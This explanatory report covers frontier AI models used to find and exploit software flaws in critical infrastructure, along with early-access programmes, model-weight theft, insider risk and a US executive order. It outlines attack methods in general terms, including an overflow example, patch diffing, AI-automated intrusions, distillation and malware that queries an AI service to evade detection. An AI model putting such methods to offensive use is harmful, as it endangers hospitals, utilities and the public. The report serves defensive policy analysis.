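# Frontier AI and the Cybersecurity of Critical Infrastructure: Early Access, Insider Risk and Model Theft

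## What critical infrastructure is, and how access to an AI model can go wrong

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have become good at finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them. Hospitals, banks, power grids and water plants run on software with such flaws. Governments and AI developers have therefore begun to give selected defenders early access to new models, so that they can fix their systems before attackers have equally capable tools. But each company, agency or contractor that gains access is another place where someone can steal the model, use it without permission or misuse it.

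### What US law counts as critical infrastructure

Congress passed the current US definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. As the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out, the test is the consequences of losing a system, so a system can qualify whoever owns it.

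Presidential directives sort these systems into 16 sectors and give each a lead agency. The Department of Homeland Security leads eight alone: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, and nuclear reactors and materials. It shares government facilities with the General Services Administration and transport with the Department of Transportation. The other six are the defence industry (Department of Defense), energy (Department of Energy), financial services (Treasury), food and agriculture (Department of Agriculture), health care (Department of Health and Human Services) and water (Environmental Protection Agency). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, coordinates the overall effort.

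Sectors are broad categories, and officials have had trouble saying which things inside them matter. Homeland Security's first national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A later priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, now wants to concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He does not count AI itself as critical infrastructure, though he thinks the data centres and communications networks behind it probably are. Depending on the definition, an early access programme for "critical infrastructure operators" could cover 88 sites or a large part of the economy.

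### Why it is hard to defend

Private companies own much of this infrastructure, including more than 80 percent in energy, according to a CISA figure on the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* page on the sector. The federal government mostly relies on voluntary cooperation, so owners decide how much security to buy and pay for it up front, while other people bear much of the damage from a failure. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a fire at a small natural gas station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their heating to keep the gas system from collapsing, and carmakers stopped production. The fire was an accident, and the utility's own investigation found that the equipment had been properly maintained, but an attacker could choose the site and day of a similar failure.

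Voluntary cooperation also depends on companies telling the government about their weaknesses, which can damage their reputation or draw a regulator's attention. From 2006, a federal advisory council gave them a legal setting for confidential talks. Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025, and press reports that spring suggested CISA might lose up to a third of its staff. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that a replacement for the council, called ANCHOR-CI, followed in July 2026.

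The equipment can also be hard to update. Unlike an office laptop, which updates itself overnight, the computer that controls a turbine or a chlorine pump may be twenty years old, and its maker may no longer issue updates. When an update does exist, installing it usually means stopping the machine, and engineers will want to test it first because a faulty update can halt a plant just as an attack can. Many operators wait until the next planned shutdown, which may be months away.

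Small operators have the least spare capacity for security work. A rural water district may have a handful of employees, none of them hired for computer security, but run products from a dozen manufacturers. If an AI model finds a hundred flaws in the district's software, that does little good unless somebody can also fix them. Andersen has said he wants to make it unnecessary for operators to have expert knowledge of every product they use, partly by working directly with the manufacturers.

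### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a water utility lets its engineers log in to the pump controls through a web page. The program behind the page reserves memory for a user name of 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to check the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction the program will run. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone could use to make the system misbehave. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case an overlong user name whose extra characters send the program to the attacker's own commands. The attacker now controls the pumps without needing a password. The *patch* is the update that removes the flaw, perhaps a single line of code that rejects any name over 64 characters.

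Real exploits are seldom this easy, because modern systems have defences against this particular trick and attackers often have to chain several flaws together. But flaws of this kind, called memory corruption, remain common and serious. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical one in a widely used database engine (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

A patch protects only the machines that have it, and its release can make the others less safe. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the change and work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. State-linked groups have used AI to analyse vulnerabilities after their disclosure, according to Bengio and colleagues. A utility that waits for its next planned shutdown to install a patch is exposed to such attacks from the patch's release until then.

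### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

The utility's engineer and a criminal would look for the missing length check in the same way. Both would read the code, look for input that the program accepts without checking, and enter a very long name to see whether anything crashes. Defenders also routinely write exploits, both to prove that a flaw is real and to test later whether the patch fixed it.

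So a model that is good at finding software flaws for defenders is also good at finding them for attackers. In the 2025 final of a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran to help defenders, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and also some that nobody had planted. Models have improved a great deal since. A developer can train its model to refuse requests to find flaws, but requests from attackers and defenders look much the same, and Bengio and colleagues warn that heavy-handed refusals hamper defenders.

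To exploit a flaw, an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to write the patch, test it and install it on every machine. Unlike attackers, operators in critical sectors also need some assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they use it in their plants. This gap is the reason for wanting defenders to have a head start, and it is why it matters so much who can use a model and in what form.

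### Holding the weights and using a hosted model

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. With *hosted access*, the file stays on servers that the developer or its cloud provider runs. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, either in a chat window or through a programming interface that lets other software send the requests.

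A developer has much more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights someone else holds. It can log requests to a hosted model, block some of them and close accounts. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, to get fresh code that antivirus programs will not recognise. The provider can disable this malware by suspending the attacker's account. It cannot cut off someone who holds the weights, and that person can also retrain the model to remove its refusals far more easily than a user of the hosted version could. Nor can a developer recall weights, whether it published them itself or a thief took them.

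Running a stolen frontier model takes a lot of hardware, which would stop most petty criminals but not a state or a well-funded company.

Distillation, in which someone collects many answers from a hosted model and trains another model to imitate them, has features of both kinds of access. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main American model families. Distillation doesn't give anyone the original model's weights, but closing the accounts used for it doesn't remove the abilities the new model has already learned.

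### Three ways access fails

**Theft of the weights.** In early 2024 a user named "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An anonymous user linked to them on the message board 4chan the same day. The model's origin was unknown at the time. Early testers found it as good as or better than Mistral's strongest open model on most tests, The Decoder reported. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat. A watermark can help trace a leaked copy to its source but can't undo the leak.

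The leak did little damage because the model was old and far from dangerous. It matters for early access because a customer's employee was able to get at the files. If partners have only hosted access, their staff have no files to post, and a thief has to target the developer or its cloud provider instead.

Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed in November 2026 that intruders using its internal credentials had reached the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" of a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are the digital keys that let a person or program log in. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describes the incomplete models as model weights. Fireworks had found the intrusion on 6 October and at first saw no sign that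 anyone had touched customers' models. On 24 October intruders got in again, this time through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks has since replaced the compromised credentials, which keeps the intruders from getting in the same way but does not affect anything they copied.

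**Use of a hosted model by people who were never given access.** In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies so that they could use it to improve their security. A group outside those companies also gained access, reportedly through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. Fortune (2026) relayed reports that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Because Anthropic kept the weights throughout, it could cut the group off, but only after discovering the unauthorized use and working out how the group was getting in.

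**Misuse by people who were admitted.** A person with a genuine account can misuse the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, with humans stepping in only for the main decisions. That attacker used a commercial service. A trusted partner could do harm that is harder to notice. For example, an engineer at a bank with early access might use the model to find an unpatched flaw in software that a thousand other banks use. If she tells a friend or sells the finding, she discloses confidential information that is as useful to a thief as the model itself, at least against that one target. The developer can close her account within minutes, but the finding stays useful to attackers until the other banks have installed a patch.

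| Failure | Example | Can the developer still cut off access? | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Mistral's leaked model, 2024 | No | The whole model, for good |
| Hosted use by people never admitted | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, once it finds the route | Answers they already have |
| Misuse by people who were admitted | AI-run intrusion reported in November 2025 | Yes, by closing the account | Exploits and findings, until operators install patches |

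### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access to the model, its weights or its results. Insiders include employees of the developer, contractors, government officials who test the model before release, and staff of partner companies, such as the customer's employee in the Mistral case. Some insiders are malicious and want money or revenge. Others are coerced, for instance by a foreign government that threatens their relatives. The largest group is probably the careless, who share a password or paste a confidential finding into the wrong chat.

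The number of people with access affects the risk of a leak more than the character of any one person. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, and that a leak was close to inevitable. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 3,000 people have access and that each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. These figures are invented, and good screening and monitoring would lower the risk from each person, but even if that risk were one in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 percent.

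An outsider who breaks in with a stolen password can be hard to tell from an insider. The first Fireworks intruders used the company's own credentials, and a system that checks only credentials would treat them as staff. Protection against hackers and protection against insiders therefore overlap a good deal, and RAND's security levels for model weights cover both. In either case, the developer has to limit what any single account can reach and watch for unusual behaviour from authorised accounts.

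## Claude Mythos Preview and the case for giving defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model had turned out to be unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners had hosted access, through Anthropic or one of three cloud providers, and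 Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and thought some of them might be less careful about who used those models. In the meantime, the makers of the world's most widely used software could look for flaws in their own products and fix them.

### What the model did in Anthropic's tests

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. To keep many copies of the model from all finding the same bug, the researchers had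 it rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then gave each copy a different file. A final copy filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

The researchers looked for *zero-days*, flaws that the software's developers don't know about, because a model can't have memorised those from its training data. Most were memory errors, like the overlong user name in the pump-control example. A standard tool detects memory errors reliably, so the researchers could rule out false reports from the model.

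The oldest flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls and has a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it by sending a start about two billion positions away, far enough to make the arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD would then treat that point as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It would delete the only gap on its list and crash when it tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry.

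Anthropic found this flaw and several dozen others in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in all. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Some of the model's other finds were less dangerous than they sound. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses, which Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to turn into a working attack. Automated tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching it.

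The biggest advance over earlier models was in writing exploits. Anthropic tested its models on a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test used a stripped-down copy of Firefox without the "sandbox" that normally confines an attack to the browser, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over anyone's computer. But in another test, the model chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In under a day and for less than $2,000, it also built a complete exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine.

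Using the model took little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

### Tests by two governments

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

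A second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of industrial control systems that run power stations and water plants. In April the model got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers. By 22 May AISI had seen the model solve both simulations, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

No one was defending either network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but AISI could not say how well the model would do against well-defended ones. Many hospitals and small utilities probably have weakly defended networks.

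Senator Mark Warner made a much stronger claim on 11 June, at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) hearing. He said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release.

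*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a milder account. An anonymous US official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems and that it had identified some vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

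*The Economist* had quoted Warner, and social media users treated his remark as confirmation that the NSA had been breached. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, the article's author, Shashank Joshi, then wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally", because the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions. In a letter opposing the government's restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter was not a reply to Warner, but if its signatories are right, other models might have done much the same in the NSA's test.

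The official's version is safer to rely on. It is still worrying, since classified systems should be among the best protected in the country. But finding flaws in a network with its owner's help is much easier than breaking in from outside.

### More flaws than anyone could fix

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

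Those companies were repairing their own code. Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, is harder to fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the first figures.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
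|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic usually tries to have an outside security firm reproduce it. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers. Roughly three quarters of the candidates had gone to neither the firms nor maintainers, and Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

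In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably issued fixes without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the 90 days had passed for all the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them in more than five months. A patch counts here as soon as the maintainer releases it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

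Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity also found that Claude overstated severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. In April, by contrast, contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Maintainers know better how people use their software, so their ratings probably deserve more weight. By those ratings, there would be considerably fewer serious flaws than the "thousands" Anthropic announced, though still far more than maintainers have patched.

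### The head-start argument

The case for early access depends on two lengths of time. Let L be the time between when defenders start using a new model and when attackers have one of comparable ability. Let P be the time defenders need to find a flaw, write a patch and install it. If P is shorter than L, defenders fix the flaw before attackers can find it with such a model, with L − P to spare. If P is longer, attackers can exploit the flaw for a period of P − L. When a developer releases a model to everyone at once, L is zero and the flaw is open to attack for all of P.

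The research group Epoch AI found on 16 October 2026, in *Open-weight models*, that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so this is roughly how long ordinary criminals have to wait for similar capabilities. This gives an estimate for L of about 180 to 210 days.

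P is harder to estimate. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Operators then have to install the patch. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. If we allow a diligent operator the same 45 days, P is 14 + 45 = 59 days, and the head start is 121 to 151 days. The table adds cases where a maintainer uses the full 90 days, a plant can't install anything until a shutdown nine months away, and the model's weights are stolen after a month.

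| Case | L (days) | P (days) | L − P (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in 14 days, installed 45 days later | 180 to 210 | 59 | 121 to 151 |
| Patch in 90 days, installed 45 days later | 180 to 210 | 135 | 45 to 75 |
| Patch in 14 days, installed at a shutdown 270 days later | 180 to 210 | 284 | −104 to −74 |
| Patch in 14 days, installed 45 days later, but weights stolen on day 30 | 30 | 59 | −29 |

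The first row is optimistic. When Anthropic gave its two-week average, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, so the average leaves out the slow ones. The calculation also leaves out the time a flaw spends waiting for review. Of the 23,019 candidates Anthropic had in May, at least about 17,000 were still unreported on 2 November, 164 days later. Some of those are surely false alarms or duplicates. For the real ones, most of L had passed before the maintainer heard of the problem.

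If Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months holds for Mythos Preview, the head start that began on 7 April ran out between early October and early November. In that case, the November count shows roughly how many flaws open-source maintainers had patched by the time it ended: 629, or one in eight of those reported to them. That is a poor result for a policy meant to get flaws fixed before attackers could find them, but each patch removed a flaw that attackers might otherwise have found.

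### How theft shortens the head start

The head start can end when open-weight developers catch up, a rival releases a similar model to everyone, or somebody steals the weights. L is the time until the earliest of these events. An early access programme has little effect on what other developers do, but it can make theft more or less likely.

In the last row of the table, a theft on day 30 turns a lead of at least 121 days into a deficit of 29 days. A theft on the first day would make L zero, as a general release does, but it would be worse in one respect, because only the chosen partners and the thief would have the model, whereas a general release makes it available to every defender. A hospital outside the programme would then face an attacker with a better tool than its own.

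Leaked findings have the same effect on a smaller scale. On 2 November, more than 4,400 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched. A thief with that list would not need the model to find them. Anthropic therefore publishes only a *hash* of each report until it is safe to reveal more. A hash is a short code computed from the report's text that can later prove the report existed without revealing its contents. Defenders also lose their head start over anyone who uses a hosted model without permission, as a group did with Mythos Preview through a contractor.

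This is why access policies come with conditions on security. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June each had to meet the company's security requirements first, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These conditions also delay defensive work, because an organisation that spends two months meeting them starts looking for its flaws two months later.

### Were attackers really behind?

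The case for a head start assumes that attackers did not already have what they needed in April. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) put its total at about 500 zero-days in open-source software. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let others check. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence against his view, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

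If an older model can find a flaw, then L was zero for that flaw, and keeping Mythos Preview from attackers protected nobody from it. Anthropic's answer is that it worried more about exploits than discovery. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The Firefox result, 181 exploits against 2, supports them, though the gap was smaller on AISI's simulated network. An expert attacker could also use a cheaper model to find the flaw and then write the exploit by hand, so the restriction probably did most to hold back attackers without that skill.

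Estimates of how far open-weight models trail also differ. In June, the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. However, CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI models, rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February, and judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

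There was still a gap in the summer, but it may have been short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If L is four months, or 120 days, a patch that takes the maintainer 90 days to write and the operator 45 days to install will be in place 15 days too late.

Attackers can also work backwards from a patch, which *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls a "roadmap to the bug". Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they ship the update that contains it. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, before users could have received the update. Attackers who work this way do not need a model that finds new flaws, and more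 patches give them more to work from. For operators, the most dangerous part of P is therefore the days after a fix becomes public and before they install it.

Anthropic also could not control its competitors. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model that it planned to release only to a small group of companies, Axios reported. But if any developer released such a model to everyone without safeguards, all defenders would lose their head start. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. By the middle of that month, Anthropic itself had publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its newer Mythos 5 model.

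### Who gets the head start

The first partners were mostly technology companies. The eleven named partners included a bank but no hospital, power company or water utility. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, health care, communications and hardware had not been well represented, and it added 150 organisations from more than 15 countries partly to correct that. They joined eight weeks after the launch. For a utility that had to search its own software, this delay reduces L by 56 days and lowers the best case in the table from 121–151 days to 65–95 days.

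Starting with software makers makes sense because one patch from Microsoft or the Linux developers protects every customer who installs it. A water utility can benefit without having access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose the June group partly on this basis, and estimated that for most of its members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But this approach helps less with software that only a few plants use, or with control systems connected to the internet by mistake. It also favours large organisations over smaller ones such as rural water districts, where an attack could still leave a town without safe water.

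Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Admitting them would lower P for many more operators, but also multiply the number of people who could leak or misuse the model. On 6 October Anthropic launched a programme with three levels of access, which security professionals apply for according to the work they do. It moved the Glasswing partners into the level called Specialized Access. A water district with no security staff would still need a supplier or contractor to apply and do the work for it.

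## Executive Order 14409 and the terms of government early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order offers the federal government a part in deciding which defenders get a new model first, a decision Anthropic had largely made alone. It also invites developers to let officials use such models before anyone else outside the company. The text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has five sections, and most of the argument since has been about the third.

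Under the policy in Section 1, the government will work with private companies to harden public and private computer systems against attack, protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", and develop the country's AI capabilities. The first two aims conflict, because hardening systems calls for wide access to the best models, which makes those models harder to protect from theft. Section 1 doesn't rank the two aims. Section 2 mostly serves the first, with a clearinghouse for software flaws and help for small operators, while Section 3 has to serve both.

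### How early access works under Section 3

Section 3(a) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified "benchmarking process" for testing how well a model can hack, with a threshold above which the model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting CISA, the Defense Department and two White House officials. Read literally, the section has the director determine only where the threshold lies, but commentators generally assume that the director also decides whether each model exceeds it.

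Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three steps. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Fortune (2026) and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* described the period as coming before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay on a legal affairs site, calls that reading mistaken, and the order's text supports the essay. The partners-only stage has no time limit, so a general release could follow a week later or never. The order also sets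 no deadline for the NSA to tell a developer whether its model is covered, or for agreeing on partners. It doesn't specify what officials should do with the model during their 30 days. They might test it, use it to search the government's own systems for flaws, or both.

"Access" is also undefined. It could mean hosted access or a copy of the weights on a government machine, which would be much riskier for the developer.

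Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This governs how officials may read Section 3 but does not reduce their powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider the order alongside the administration's other actions, such as making Anthropic suspend access to a model.

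Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It creates no new crimes and relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Someone who steals a model is a priority under this section only if they used AI to do it. An employee who walks out with the weights on a drive would still be subject to other laws, such as those on trade secrets. But Section 4 does not prioritize that case, even though Section 1 names theft of intellectual property as a main concern.

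### Six safeguards without definitions

The order makes the government's access "subject to appropriate" requirements of six kinds, which it lists but does not define. The table therefore uses their ordinary meanings, and the examples in the last column do not come from the order.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | What a requirement might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Outsiders learn what a developer showed officials, such as an unannounced model's abilities | Only named officials see the test results |
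| Cybersecurity | Hackers break into an agency and copy the model or use it | Testing on machines cut off from the internet |
| Insider risk | An official or contractor with permission to use the model steals or misuses it | Screening, activity logs, and two people to approve any copy |
| Intellectual property | The model's design reaches a competitor, or someone trains a rival on its answers | The developer keeps ownership, and nobody may train on the answers |
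| Use | Officials who received the model for testing put it to other purposes | A list of permitted tasks |
| Nondisclosure | Someone who properly learned a secret passes it on | A signed promise, with penalties |

The limit on use may be the hardest to agree on. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, the administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered. It also spies on foreign networks and could use a strong hacking model for that. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their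 staff. A developer would want to know whether a model it had handed over for a month of testing could be made available to those staff too.

Nondisclosure can also work against the order's first aim. If an NSA tester uses a covered model to find a flaw in a water plant's control software, a strict promise of silence protects the model developer's secrets and keeps the flaw from criminals, but it could also keep the tester from warning the software's maker. Any workable rule needs an exception for that warning.

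The clause has two larger gaps. First, it covers only the government's access. The next paragraph of Section 3(b), on trusted partners, lists no safeguards, although a group of outsiders had already got into Mythos Preview through a contractor rather than a government agency. Second, a developer could not sue under the order if an agency were careless with its model, because Section 5 contains the standard statement that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States in court. The developer would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

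In August, the White House finalised the framework that was supposed to fill in these terms but did not publish it, according to CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The testing agreements that came first

Developers had been giving the government early access for some time. In August 2024, under President Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

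On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that more than 40 evaluations have been completed. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased and others were of models already on the market, but NIST does not break the total down by developer or describe what changed as a result. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements provided for no public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could influence how and when a model came out.

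Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, because evaluators can't measure how well a model writes exploits if it refuses to write them. This makes a leak more dangerous, because a thief who got into the test version might not have to work around any refusals, as they would with the ordinary hosted version. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and one way to do that is to install a copy of the model there.

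The order doesn't mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult NIST, among others, through the Secretary of Commerce, but the NSA sets the threshold. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, covering biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. (The centre was renamed after Trump told agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Developers could therefore face two sets of federal testers, one of which works in secret. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI's staff now answered informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

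### From 90 days to 30

Alarm over Mythos Preview at first pushed the administration towards a stricter policy. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. By May the White House had a milder draft, and it invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21st. That draft had the same six safeguards and licensing disclaimer as the final order, word for word, but it gave the government up to 90 days with a model.

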